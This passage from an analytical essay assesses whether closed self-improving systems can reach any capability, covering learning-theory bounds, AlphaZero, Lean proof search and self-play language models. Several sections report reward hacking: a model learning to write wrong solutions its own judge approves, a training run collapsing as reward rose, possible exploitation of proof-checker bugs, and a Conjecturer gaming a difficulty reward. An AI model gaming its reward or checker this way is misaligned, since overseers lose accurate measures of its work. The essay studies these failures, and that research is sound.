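where g is a program that lists the members of a particular infinite set. B should therefore choose x₂ so that the total lies outside the set. This is always possible, because infinitely many numbers lie outside it. But the logician Emil Post had constructed the set so that no program can list infinitely many numbers outside it. A program that always won as B would do just that, if somebody fed it ever larger opening numbers and wrote down the totals.

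A simple program can referee the game, so the goal is clear and the verdict is prompt. Practice also works for one opening number at a time. If A keeps trying every possible x₃, and B moves on to the next total after each loss, B will settle on a safe total after finitely many losses. However, no program can calculate in advance how many games this will take, and B can never tell that it has finished. A finite number of games can't prepare B for every opening.

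"Any desired capability" must therefore mean any capability that some program could have. Even then, the computing power required may be more than anyone could build. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that learning the best reply to a fixed opponent can be as hard as recovering a certain kind of hidden rule from noisy data, a problem that experts believe no fast algorithm can solve.

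### Whether the claim is true by definition

A defender of the claim could reply that none of these cases meets the conditions. The rock-paper-scissors player received misaligned feedback, since beating the latest version is not what the observer wanted. The ant's network lacked capacity. No resources are sufficient for an uncomputable task. This reply is always available, because Schaul never says how informative feedback must be to be "sufficiently" informative, or which experience is "broad enough". If the only way to tell whether the conditions hold is to see whether the agent succeeds, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

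The objection loses its force if the conditions can be stated beforehand, in definite amounts, with a proof that success follows. Learning theorists have done this for finite problems. Consider an agent that acts for H steps in each episode and can meet S different situations, with A possible actions in each. After every action it sees the true reward and the next situation, and the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and H. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one algorithm will, with high probability, find a policy within ε of the best possible average total after about

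SAH³/ε² episodes

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Apart from such factors, no algorithm can guarantee the same with fewer.

The algorithm records what has followed each action in each situation and uses these records to estimate how much reward the action will lead to. It adds a bonus to each estimate, larger for actions it has seldom tried, and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus favors unfamiliar actions until the agent has tried them often enough to estimate their reward well. The algorithm therefore produces the coverage it needs, so coverage doesn't have to be assumed.

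Take a problem with 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 20 steps, and let the margin ε be 1 point out of a possible 20. The formula gives

1,000 × 10 × 20³ / 1² = 80 million episodes.

There are 10^20,000 policies that always do the same thing in the same situation at the same step, so the agent doesn't have to try them all. It may have to store about 200 million estimates of what each action leads to. Someone who knew the size of the problem could check all these requirements before the agent started, which answers the charge of tautology for problems of this kind.

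The theory also has a counterpart to "any desired capability". *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes methods in which an agent explores before anyone has specified a reward, and can later compute a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward it is given. This multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly another factor of S, bringing it to 80 billion in the example.

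Self-play has similar guarantees. For finite two-player games, *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that about H³SAB/ε² games are enough to find a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching, where B is the number of actions the opponent has. With 10 actions on each side, the example would take about 800 million games. An algorithm with this guarantee can't keep cycling forever in rock-paper-scissors.

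These theorems depend on assumptions that an open-ended language system doesn't satisfy.

| Assumption | Open-ended language system |
|---|---|
| There are few enough situations to meet them repeatedly | Almost every long text is new |
| The agent sees the true reward | The agent sees a proxy |
| Each episode starts afresh, from the same range of situations | Earlier outputs become part of later inputs |
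| The rules stay fixed | Tasks, opponents and learned judges may change with the agent |
| The number of steps is fixed | A proof or an investigation may take any number of steps |
| The agent keeps a separate estimate for every case | A network has to generalise, and may stop learning |

The first assumption is especially restrictive. For a language agent, the situation is the whole text so far, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 texts of twenty words. A bound that grows in proportion to the number of situations is then useless. (The thirty-button lock stays hard for the same reason, since the agent has to treat every sequence of presses as a separate situation.)

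Some theorems replace the number of situations with a measure of how much structure they share. According to Steier, if the rewards and the next situation depend linearly on d known features of the current situation and action, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough. With d = 100 features, H = 20 steps and a margin of ε = 1 point, this is 160 billion episodes, however many situations there are. But Steier warns that applying the bound to the features of an arbitrary deep network can create false confidence, because rewards and transitions need not be linear in them. Nobody has proved that language, judged by an observer's idea of quality, has this kind of structure.

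### How learning can undo the conditions

Replacing the true reward with a proxy creates a further difficulty because the conditions then affect one another. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 10 per cent of its attempts. A judge gives correct answers 99 points and nearly all wrong answers far fewer, but it gives one kind of wrong answer 100 points. The model produces that kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts. The system draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

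| Answers drawn | Chance that the kept answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

The model and the judge are the same in every row. Someone who tested the system with 100 draws would conclude that the feedback was almost perfectly aligned, but with a thousand times as much computation, the system is almost certain to choose a wrong answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among samples, and that the gap between proxy and true reward grows with the strength of optimisation. Training makes the problem worse by making the exploit more common once the agent has found it.

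One such failure appears in the training log in *What Broke & Why* (2026). The reward was a sum of several terms, of which correctness was the hardest to earn. The reward and the model's accuracy on held-out questions rose together early in training, then diverged, and the run collapsed at step 1302. The developers suspected that long answers were being cut off, so they doubled the length limit, but the run had collapsed again by step 1416. The model had learned to earn the other terms of the reward without answering correctly.

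Rewards that a model supplies itself can fail in the same way, as majority voting did for He and colleagues and in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had a model judge its own solutions and kept training it long after its accuracy stopped rising. Eventually the model learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept increasing. Giving the judge the correct answers for 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse. The designers of a closed system could store such answers at the start, but it is unknown whether so few would be enough for problems much harder than the stored ones.

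Schaul requires feedback to stay aligned throughout, so these runs break his first condition and don't refute his claim. But they show that designers can't treat the third condition as a separate matter that more hardware will settle. More computing power and wider exploration help an agent find the judge's mistakes as well as good behaviour, so a proxy that is good enough for a weak agent may not be good enough for a strong one.

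Many researchers have responded by improving the judge along with the agent. Chen and colleagues count at least five independent versions of this approach in 2026. They leave open whether it escapes the loop in which a system confirms its own judgments or only adds another level to that loop. They mention one training loop that detected that its own proxy had become corrupted and changed its search in response. They consider this the first practical sign that escape may be possible.

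### The strongest version that survives

The cases above leave a narrower claim standing:

For broad classes of problems, a single learning algorithm, chosen in advance, can bring an agent in a closed system within any chosen margin of the best possible performance. This requires signals that show which of the agent's options the observer would prefer, wherever training leads. The algorithm must also keep reaching the situations that matter, and the agent's memory, computing time and ability to learn must last until it has finished.

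The claim that the three conditions are jointly sufficient has been proved for finite problems with fixed rules, fresh starts and the true reward, and the proof includes how much experience is enough. The claim is still a conjecture for an agent that learns through language, because nobody has specified the class of problems, the algorithm or the amount of experience needed.

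## Board games and formal proof

Schaul's conditions come closest to holding in board games and formal mathematics, because in both a program can check whether an agent has succeeded. Board games are the easier case because their rules also define the agent's goal.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network produces a probability for every move (p) and a forecast of the result (v), from −1 for certain loss to +1 for certain win. Its parameters are random at first, so both outputs are useless. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how search and self-play turn this network into a strong player.

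Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network forecasts the result, and the search averages these forecasts for each move. Promising moves get a larger share of the simulations, and these shares become the new move probabilities, π. The program then draws its move from π. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules give a result, z, of +1, 0 or −1.

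Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the forecasts get closer to the actual results, and the second as the network's move probabilities get closer to the search's. The third penalizes large parameters. The improved network guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from.

The counters game shows why this works. Suppose the search looks only one move ahead. In the first round of training, it finds that a player facing one, two or three counters can win at once, and the network learns this. In the second round, it finds that every move from four counters leaves the opponent one of those winning piles, so four is a losing pile. In the third, it finds that five, six and seven are winning piles, because the player can leave four. Two more rounds settle eight, nine and ten. Although the search never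 looks more than one move ahead, knowledge of the ending spreads back to the start of the game. A chess network can only approximate such knowledge, and Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging many forecasts helps cancel its errors.

"Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm" trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, with nearly the same settings. Each network then played 100 games against a strong program for its game, at one minute per move.

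| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's network guided the search far more effectively.

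The designers supplied the complete rules, a way of representing the board as a grid, and a limit on the length of games. They also supplied the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random noise added to the network's probabilities for exploration. The matches against Stockfish had no effect on training, so the system was closed in Schaul's sense.

### What a two-player game supplies

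Chess, shogi and Go are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The result of a game can therefore be used to grade both players, and no judge has to estimate how good the moves were. The grade is exact because the observer also wants the program to win by the rules. If the observer wanted something else from a chess program, such as games that would help a beginner, the result would not be guaranteed to measure it.

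The game also supplies opponents of the right strength. Each result carries one bit of information if a player wins half its games and loses the rest, but only about 0.08 bits on average if it wins one game in a hundred. A beginner that trained against Stockfish would lose almost every game and have almost no wins to compare with its losses. In self-play, both sides start out playing badly, so even random moves produce wins and losses. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the learner, so nobody has to plan a sequence of harder opponents.

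AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of AlphaZero, generated games with its best player so far and replaced that player only when a new one won 55 per cent of the games in a test match. AlphaZero always generates games with its latest network. This would make it cycle between strategies in rock-paper-scissors, but it suits games that are close to transitive, where a player that beats the latest version usually beats earlier ones too.

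Coverage is less certain. During training, AlphaZero independently discovered all twelve of the most popular human chess openings, and it beat Stockfish in matches that started from each of them. Its experience therefore included much of what chess players care about. But self-play does not guarantee that an agent will meet every kind of position, as the defeats of superhuman Go programs showed.

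### Schaul's proof-searching system

In mathematics, as in a board game, fixed rules determine which steps are legal. Schaul uses mathematics for his one worked example of a closed system, in which an agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The designers supply a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose small core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. They also supply a collection C of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty store L for lemmas, which are intermediate results that help to prove others.

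The agent receives +1 for each new proof of a statement in C that the checker accepts. It may also write its own statements and add them to L. Schaul expects it to learn to break theorems into parts, write reusable lemmas, and prove a growing share of C. Eventually the agent proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer, who wanted only that proof, stops the system.

Schaul admits in a footnote that choosing mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. But the proxy is still quite different from the observer's standard, because the agent's reward counts proofs, whereas the observer's score is zero until one particular proof appears. Schaul's definition of an improvement process requires rising performance, and this observer would see none until then. The reward also needs careful wording, because if a second proof of the same theorem counted as new, the agent could collect rewards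 forever by padding proofs it already had.

Finding the proof is a problem of coverage. In principle it needs no learning, because a program that wrote out every possible text in order of length and ran the checker on each would eventually find a proof of any provable statement. But with an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^200 texts that are 100 characters long, far too many to check.

Storing proved lemmas is meant to make the search manageable. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas, each building on the one before, and the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving the next lemma on each attempt. Without storage, it would have to prove all five in a single attempt, which would happen about once in 10^15 attempts. If it can store each lemma once proved, it needs about 5,000 attempts in total.

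However, the agent must first think of the right lemmas. If a hundred equally plausible lemmas follow from each one, there are ten billion chains of five, and perhaps only one leads to the theorem. The agent gets no reward for a lemma until it helps to prove something in C. C therefore has to contain statements at many levels of difficulty, close enough together for the agent to get from one level to the next. If C had nothing between textbook exercises and the Riemann hypothesis, the agent would stop getting rewards once it had done the exercises. In his example, Schaul assumes that the frontier will reach the hypothesis.

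### How the Riemann hypothesis was proved

Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, all the nontrivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. This limits as tightly as possible how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

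The observer in Schaul's example would now be satisfied, but the work differed from the example in most other respects.

| | Schaul's example | The proof of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Lean or something similar | Lean |
| Starting material | A collection of theorems and conjectures | A model trained on human writing, including mathematics, and Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics |
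| Input during the work | None | A mathematician's guidance and new results |
| Lemmas | A store that grows from nothing | About 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the finished archive |
| The person's part | Watching, then stopping the system | Taking part in the search |

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account at length. Alpöge says he was working towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation, from which point Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof descends from an argument that had settled a similar hypothesis in another part of mathematics, and that argument relied on a notion of multiplicity with no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude made the decisive suggestion of imitating it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and worked out how long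 the chain should be.

Mathematics also came in from outside during the work. Mowshowitz points out that Alpöge's timeline, which ends on 16 November, starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report describing months of repeated, expert-guided work. The report also quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

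The proof therefore supports part of Schaul's case, even though it is not an example of a closed system reaching its goal and the agent did not start from axioms. None of the ingredients came from measuring the physical world, so a closed system with the same model and the same literature could in principle have found the proof. Nobody has shown that it would have done so without Alpöge. An earlier attempt illustrates the difficulty. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to prove the hypothesis, had failed but had unintentionally improved a related bound, which was progress but not the result the observer cared about.

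Another Anthropic project came closer to the structure of Schaul's example. Starting in August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, though, so the agents were following a route that people had found, which is much easier to cover than unknown mathematics.

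### How exact a proof checker is

The Riemann proof is a severe test of the feedback that Schaul's system relies on, because nobody could judge the proof by reading it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that when the proof was announced, no one, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. Lean's check did not require anyone to understand the proof.

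A checker can establish only that a proof is valid for the formal statement, so someone has to make sure the statement means what mathematicians intend. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities could rely on a definition that experts had already examined, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly what was defined. A closed system with thousands of formal conjectures would need the same assurance for each one before the system started.

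The checker may also contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. A bug in an ordinary test suite may let a few faulty programs through, but a bug in a proof checker can be worse because anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that could get a single contradiction past the checker could collect the reward for every statement in C. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to, but training would reinforce the exploit if an agent stumbled on it.

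People have responded by running several independent checkers on the same proof, since the checkers are unlikely to share a bug, and by writing checkers that have been formally proved sound. Breitner wrote a checker of the second kind, which was among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof. A closed system could use both remedies if its designers installed them at the start.

### Choosing what to prove

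Every chess game starts from the same position, but in mathematics someone has to choose which statement to work on, and the rules of logic don't indicate which statements are worth the effort. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, call this a crucial and often neglected difference between mathematics and board games. Their agent, Minimo, makes this choice itself.

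Minimo starts with the axioms of one small field and a language model with random parameters. A separate procedure limits the model to symbols that keep a statement well formed, so even the untrained model produces valid conjectures. The same model then guides a search for proofs, much as AlphaZero's network guides its search for moves. Successful proofs become training data for both conjecturing and proving, and the agent tries to generate conjectures that are hard for it but that it can still prove.

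Most proof searches fail at first, which would leave the agent with little to learn from. Minimo looks through its failed searches for other statements it proved along the way, and relabels the searches as successful proofs of those statements. This yielded hundreds of new true conjectures with proofs. Relabeling eases the coverage problem, but it wouldn't help with the thirty-button lock, because a failed attempt at the lock opens nothing else.

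Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, and in all three it learned to prove harder conjectures. It also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and from a teaching game about the natural numbers, although neither was part of its training. The domains were small, but the system was closed and began with almost nothing.

However, a problem can be hard but provable without being good mathematics. The product of two twenty-digit numbers is hard to work out by hand and can be proved correct, but nobody needs a theorem about it. An agent rewarded only for difficulty may spend its time on such problems.

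### Self-play with a guide

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to this reward over a long training run. The goal is to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 problems in Lean, which range from school mathematics to undergraduate level. One copy of a language model, the Solver, writes proofs. A second copy, the Conjecturer, writes a simpler, related practice problem for each problem the Solver has not yet solved. The Solver makes eight attempts at each problem, and Lean checks them.

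In earlier methods of this type, the Conjecturer's reward usually depends only on how often the Solver succeeds. In Bailey and colleagues' version, the reward is zero if all attempts fail or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem that the Solver gets right once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875.

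A problem can be difficult because it is messy. When the Conjecturer trained on this reward alone, more than 80 per cent of its problems eventually required a proof that at least one of several claims was true, compared with less than 10 per cent of the target problems. The conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such problems could earn a high reward because one true claim is enough to make the whole statement provable, while the clutter around it makes the Solver fail often. The Conjecturer produced more usable training problems than before, but they helped less with the targets. Lean's verdicts were correct throughout, but the reward for choosing problems was flawed, and Lean could not check it.

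Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide. It scores each practice problem on how closely it relates to its target and how cleanly it is written. A clean problem has a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by the difficulty score. A messy problem that scores 0.875 for difficulty and 0.1 from the Guide earns about 0.09, while a clean one that scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.9 from the Guide earns 0.45.

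With the Guide, the Conjecturer's problems kept roughly the same length and form as the targets. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. Comparing self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model is more informative. Self-play passed the estimated long-run limit of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. It also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it had generated twice as many outputs by that point.

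Bailey and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Result on the target problems |
|---|---|
| Full method | Estimated long-run solve rate of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Estimated long-run solve rate of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer not trained | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, worse than both versions above |
| No Guide, and Conjecturer not shown the targets | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

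The Guide's contribution is modest, and the estimates can vary by about 1.1 per cent. Without training, the Conjecturer soon stopped producing problems that were difficult for the Solver. In the last row, which is the most relevant to Schaul's example, the Conjecturer wasn't shown the targets. It still wrote plenty of difficult problems, but they were useless for solving the ones that people had supplied. The loop depends on those 3,323 problems for its direction, as Schaul's system depends on C.

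The designers' judgement also shaped the Guide's instructions. They watched a long test run, noted what was wrong with the problems it produced, and told the Guide to mark such problems down. Nobody can make this kind of repair once a closed system is running. The Guide never learns, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would have to learn for the hardest problems, since what makes a good practice problem changes as the Solver improves.

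The Solver can also deprive the Conjecturer of feedback. With one common training method, the Solver's answers soon became almost identical from one attempt to the next, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward for either kind of problem, and it stopped learning.

### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which such a loop can keep expanding. They represent all theorems as points in a graph. Two theorems may be neighbours, joined by a line, only if every prover under consideration has nearly the same chance of proving either one. The framework makes five assumptions.

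1. The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. Training on theorems with known proofs produces a prover that succeeds with a probability of at least p on all but a small share, ε, of theorems like them.
3. A prover's chances of success on two neighbouring theorems differ by no more than p/2.
4. The system can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite and well connected. For any finite set of theorems, the lines leading out of the set make up at least a fixed fraction, 1/κ, of all the line-ends at its members.

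In each round, the system trains its prover and moves from known theorems to randomly chosen neighbours. If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability at least p, it will succeed on the neighbour with probability at least p/2, so a limited number of attempts should produce a proof that the checker accepts. The new theorems and their proofs become the training data for the next round.

Chen and Li prove that, if ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the prover can handle after t rounds is at least a constant times

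((1 − ε)/(1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

For example, suppose that every theorem has three neighbours and the graph has no loops. In any finite set of theorems, more than a third of the line-ends then belong to lines leading out of the set, so κ can be 3. If ε is 0.01, the guaranteed minimum grows by about 10 per cent per round, or roughly 12,000-fold in a hundred rounds.

How far the loop can get depends on how the theorems are connected. If they formed a single line, a block of a thousand neighbours would connect to only two other theorems, and the loop could add at most one at each end per round. Chen and Li's illustration of neighbouring theorems has a similar structure. Each theorem states that some power of a fixed element g equals a given element h, and the proof is the exponent. Anyone who knows the exponent for h can get the one for h × g by adding 1. The theorems therefore form a ring, and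 in a group with 10^77 elements, a system that moved one step at a time would never reach most of them. The example satisfies the assumption about neighbours but not the one about connectivity.

No one has measured whether real mathematics is well connected in this sense. The second assumption is also demanding, because it requires training to keep working however far the theorems move from the original supply. Still, the result gives a precise version of an assumption behind Schaul's example, that every advance puts enough new theorems within reach.

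Exponential growth in the number of theorems does not guarantee reaching a particular theorem. In a tree where each theorem has three neighbours, more than 1.6 trillion theorems lie exactly forty steps from the starting point. The branching that makes exponential growth possible also makes a random expansion unlikely to reach the one theorem an observer wants. Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer avoids some of this wasted search because it starts from the targets.

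The result also doesn't guarantee that any of the new theorems are worth proving. Chen and Li acknowledge that most of them could be closely related, such as ever more complicated sums. They propose counting both the theorems a prover can prove and those within a few steps of what it already knows. If two provers can each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two clusters has more new theorems within reach than the one whose theorems are all in one cluster. They also describe a way of choosing neighbours that increases this spread. This should make a system less likely to produce endless variations on one idea, but it could still produce diverse theorems that don't address what mathematicians want to know. The starting material has to include what mathematicians care about, either as a list of targets or as a judge trained to recognise good mathematics.

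## Training language models on their own tasks

No program can tell whether an arbitrary piece of writing is good, so the methods that work for chess and formal proof don't carry over directly to language. Schaul proposes having an agent play many language games, each narrow enough for a program or a reliable critic to score.

Schaul takes the term "language game" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from the activities people use them in. In Schaul's version, code sets the rules and the scoring. Debate, negotiation and attempts to break through another model's safeguards can all be language games. Schaul admits that the definition is almost a tautology, because any interactive way of producing data counts as a language game if it comes with a computable score. The important questions are therefore how many games there are and how the system chooses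 among them.

Designers can write a dependable score for a negotiation (the money each side ends up with) or for a guessing game (the number of questions used), but nobody knows how to write one for good judgement in general. A large collection of games would widen coverage by provoking varied strategies. It would also ease the alignment problem, because no single game would have to match the observer's purpose. A negotiation game may reward bluffing, which the observer dislikes, and still teach planning. A higher-level critic, which Schaul calls a meta-critic, would only have to judge whether playing a game did more good than harm, and could do so after the agent had played for a while. Schaul thinks it may be much easier to notice bad behaviour than to design a game that prevents it.

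Even a poor critic can choose useful games if its errors are random. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate games, whose true effects on the agent's performance vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, and the critic's estimates contain random errors of the same size. On average, the game with the highest estimate will appear to add about 4.6 points and actually add about 2.3. But if a game trains the agent to write whatever the critic overrates, the critic will overestimate that game's benefit and rank it too high.

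One objection is that the critic still needs a standard for overall performance to judge whether a game helps overall, and the designers could not write that standard down. Schaul would let them include sample tasks, which could guide the critic, but the choice of games would then be only as good as the sample. Chen and colleagues similarly write in their survey that stronger checkers help to verify results but not to decide what deserves evaluation.

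Schaul concedes part of this. He suggests that the agent might eventually choose its own games and, since games are code, write new ones. The agent would then be directing its own improvement, which Schaul treats as a larger game and says lacks the well-defined feedback of the small ones. He leaves open whether a measure such as learning progress would preserve coverage and alignment. Learning progress did guide Cowsik and colleagues' generator towards useful programs, but an agent can also score well on this measure by rapidly getting better at flattering a judge.

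The games could also change as training goes on. Models could swap roles, so that the one asking questions in one game answers them in the next. A game could reward several qualities, and its rules could change once the players had mastered them. New roles and rules should make the data more varied. Using several rewards makes it harder for a model to score well with a single trick, although somebody still has to decide how much each reward counts. People could add new information by joining the games, but the system would then no longer be closed.

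### Models that set their own exercises

Existing systems carry out parts of this scheme. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models without any collection of practice problems. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to tasks with no single right answer. All four systems start from a pretrained model, so "zero data", a phrase in two of the titles, means no further training examples.

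| System | Who sets the tasks | Who checks | What people supplied besides the model | Gain on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | Python, three task formats, filters for unsafe or random programs | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, code and mathematics: 40.2 to 50.4 |
| R-Zero | A second copy of the model | A majority vote of the model's answers | No outside checker | Qwen3-4B-Base: +6.5 in mathematics, +7.5 in general reasoning |
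| SPIRAL | The rules of three games, and the model as its own opponent | The rules | The three games | Qwen3-4B-Base, eight reasoning tests: 34.0 to 44.5 |
| SCOPE | A second copy of the model, working from documents | A frozen copy of the model | Wikipedia and a search tool | Qwen2.5-7B, eight open-ended tests: 24.4 to 34.8 |

The tests differ, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable from row to row.

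In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves tasks, each involving a short program, an input and its output. For example, a program might double each number in a list and add up the results, turning 1, 2, 3 into 12. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces 12, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Zhao and colleagues call these deduction, abduction and induction. Python runs the program, so the proposer does not need to know the right answer. The designers started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but say the model could have started without it.

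The proposer's reward resembles the difficulty score that led Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer to write messy problems. The reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise rises as the solver succeeds less often. It is therefore highest for tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty.

Although the model practised only on programs, its average score in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Its overall average was 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model trained to follow instructions, already scored 37.0 in mathematics. Much of the gain may therefore come from skills that the model had acquired in pretraining but seldom used before this training. The gain increased with model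 size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

R-Zero trains two copies of a model separately. The Challenger sets problems near the limit of what the Solver can do, and the Solver answers them. R-Zero has no equivalent of Python to check the answers, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, which carries the risks of majority voting. Huang and colleagues report that the benefits extended beyond mathematics, with Qwen3-8B-Base gaining 3.8 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

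Other systems build on this pair. *Agent0* trains two competing agents from one model and lets them use tools. *G-Zero* (2026) targets open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a Judge to the Challenger and Solver.

### Learning to reason from three games

SPIRAL is the closest to Schaul's language games. A model plays noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game against itself, writing out its reasoning before each move. The rules give the winner +1 and the loser −1. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not train the model on any mathematics, but its average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning rose by 10.5 points. A version trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model gained only 5.7 points.

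Success depended on a small correction to the rewards. Some roles have an advantage, such as moving first, and a win from a strong position is weak evidence of good reasoning. The system therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the player's reward. If first players average +0.2 and second players −0.2, a win counts for 0.8 in the first role and 1.2 in the second. Without the correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its test scores fell from 44 to 40 per cent. With the correction, they rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

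Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, improved the model's reasoning less than self-play did, although its win rate against that opponent rose from zero to 62.5 per cent. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting patterns in the opponent's play. In self-play, the model won between 50 and 53 per cent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, which they take as a sign that the opponent gets harder to beat as the model improves. But a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy, as would one that cycled between strategies without getting better, so the evidence of progress comes from the reasoning tests.

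The results give only modest support to Schaul's emphasis on many games. Training on poker alone raised the reasoning average from 34.0 to 43.4, and adding the other two games raised it to 44.5. Variety helped more in tests on six games, three of them new to the models. The model trained on all three original games won 59.5 per cent of the time against a fixed opponent, compared with 52.9 per cent for the best model trained on a single game. Three games are also very few, and people chose each one for the kind of reasoning it seemed likely to teach, so SPIRAL does not test whether an automatic critic could choose them.

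### Why the gains fade

Early gains in such systems often do not last. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that trained on answers it had labelled itself. Its average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds brought little improvement or a decline. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite similar problems in R-Zero, whose performance peaked early and then fell, and in Absolute Zero, whose task proposer tended to drift towards programs that simply return their input.

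Liu, Qi and colleagues explain this by looking at what the tasks contain. One model acts as proposer, solver and verifier, so the tasks, answers and verdicts all come from the same pretrained parameters. More tasks help only if they contain structure that the solver has not yet learned but can learn, and which tasks meet this condition changes as the solver improves. They measure how much a given solver can learn from a set of tasks using epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited resources can extract.

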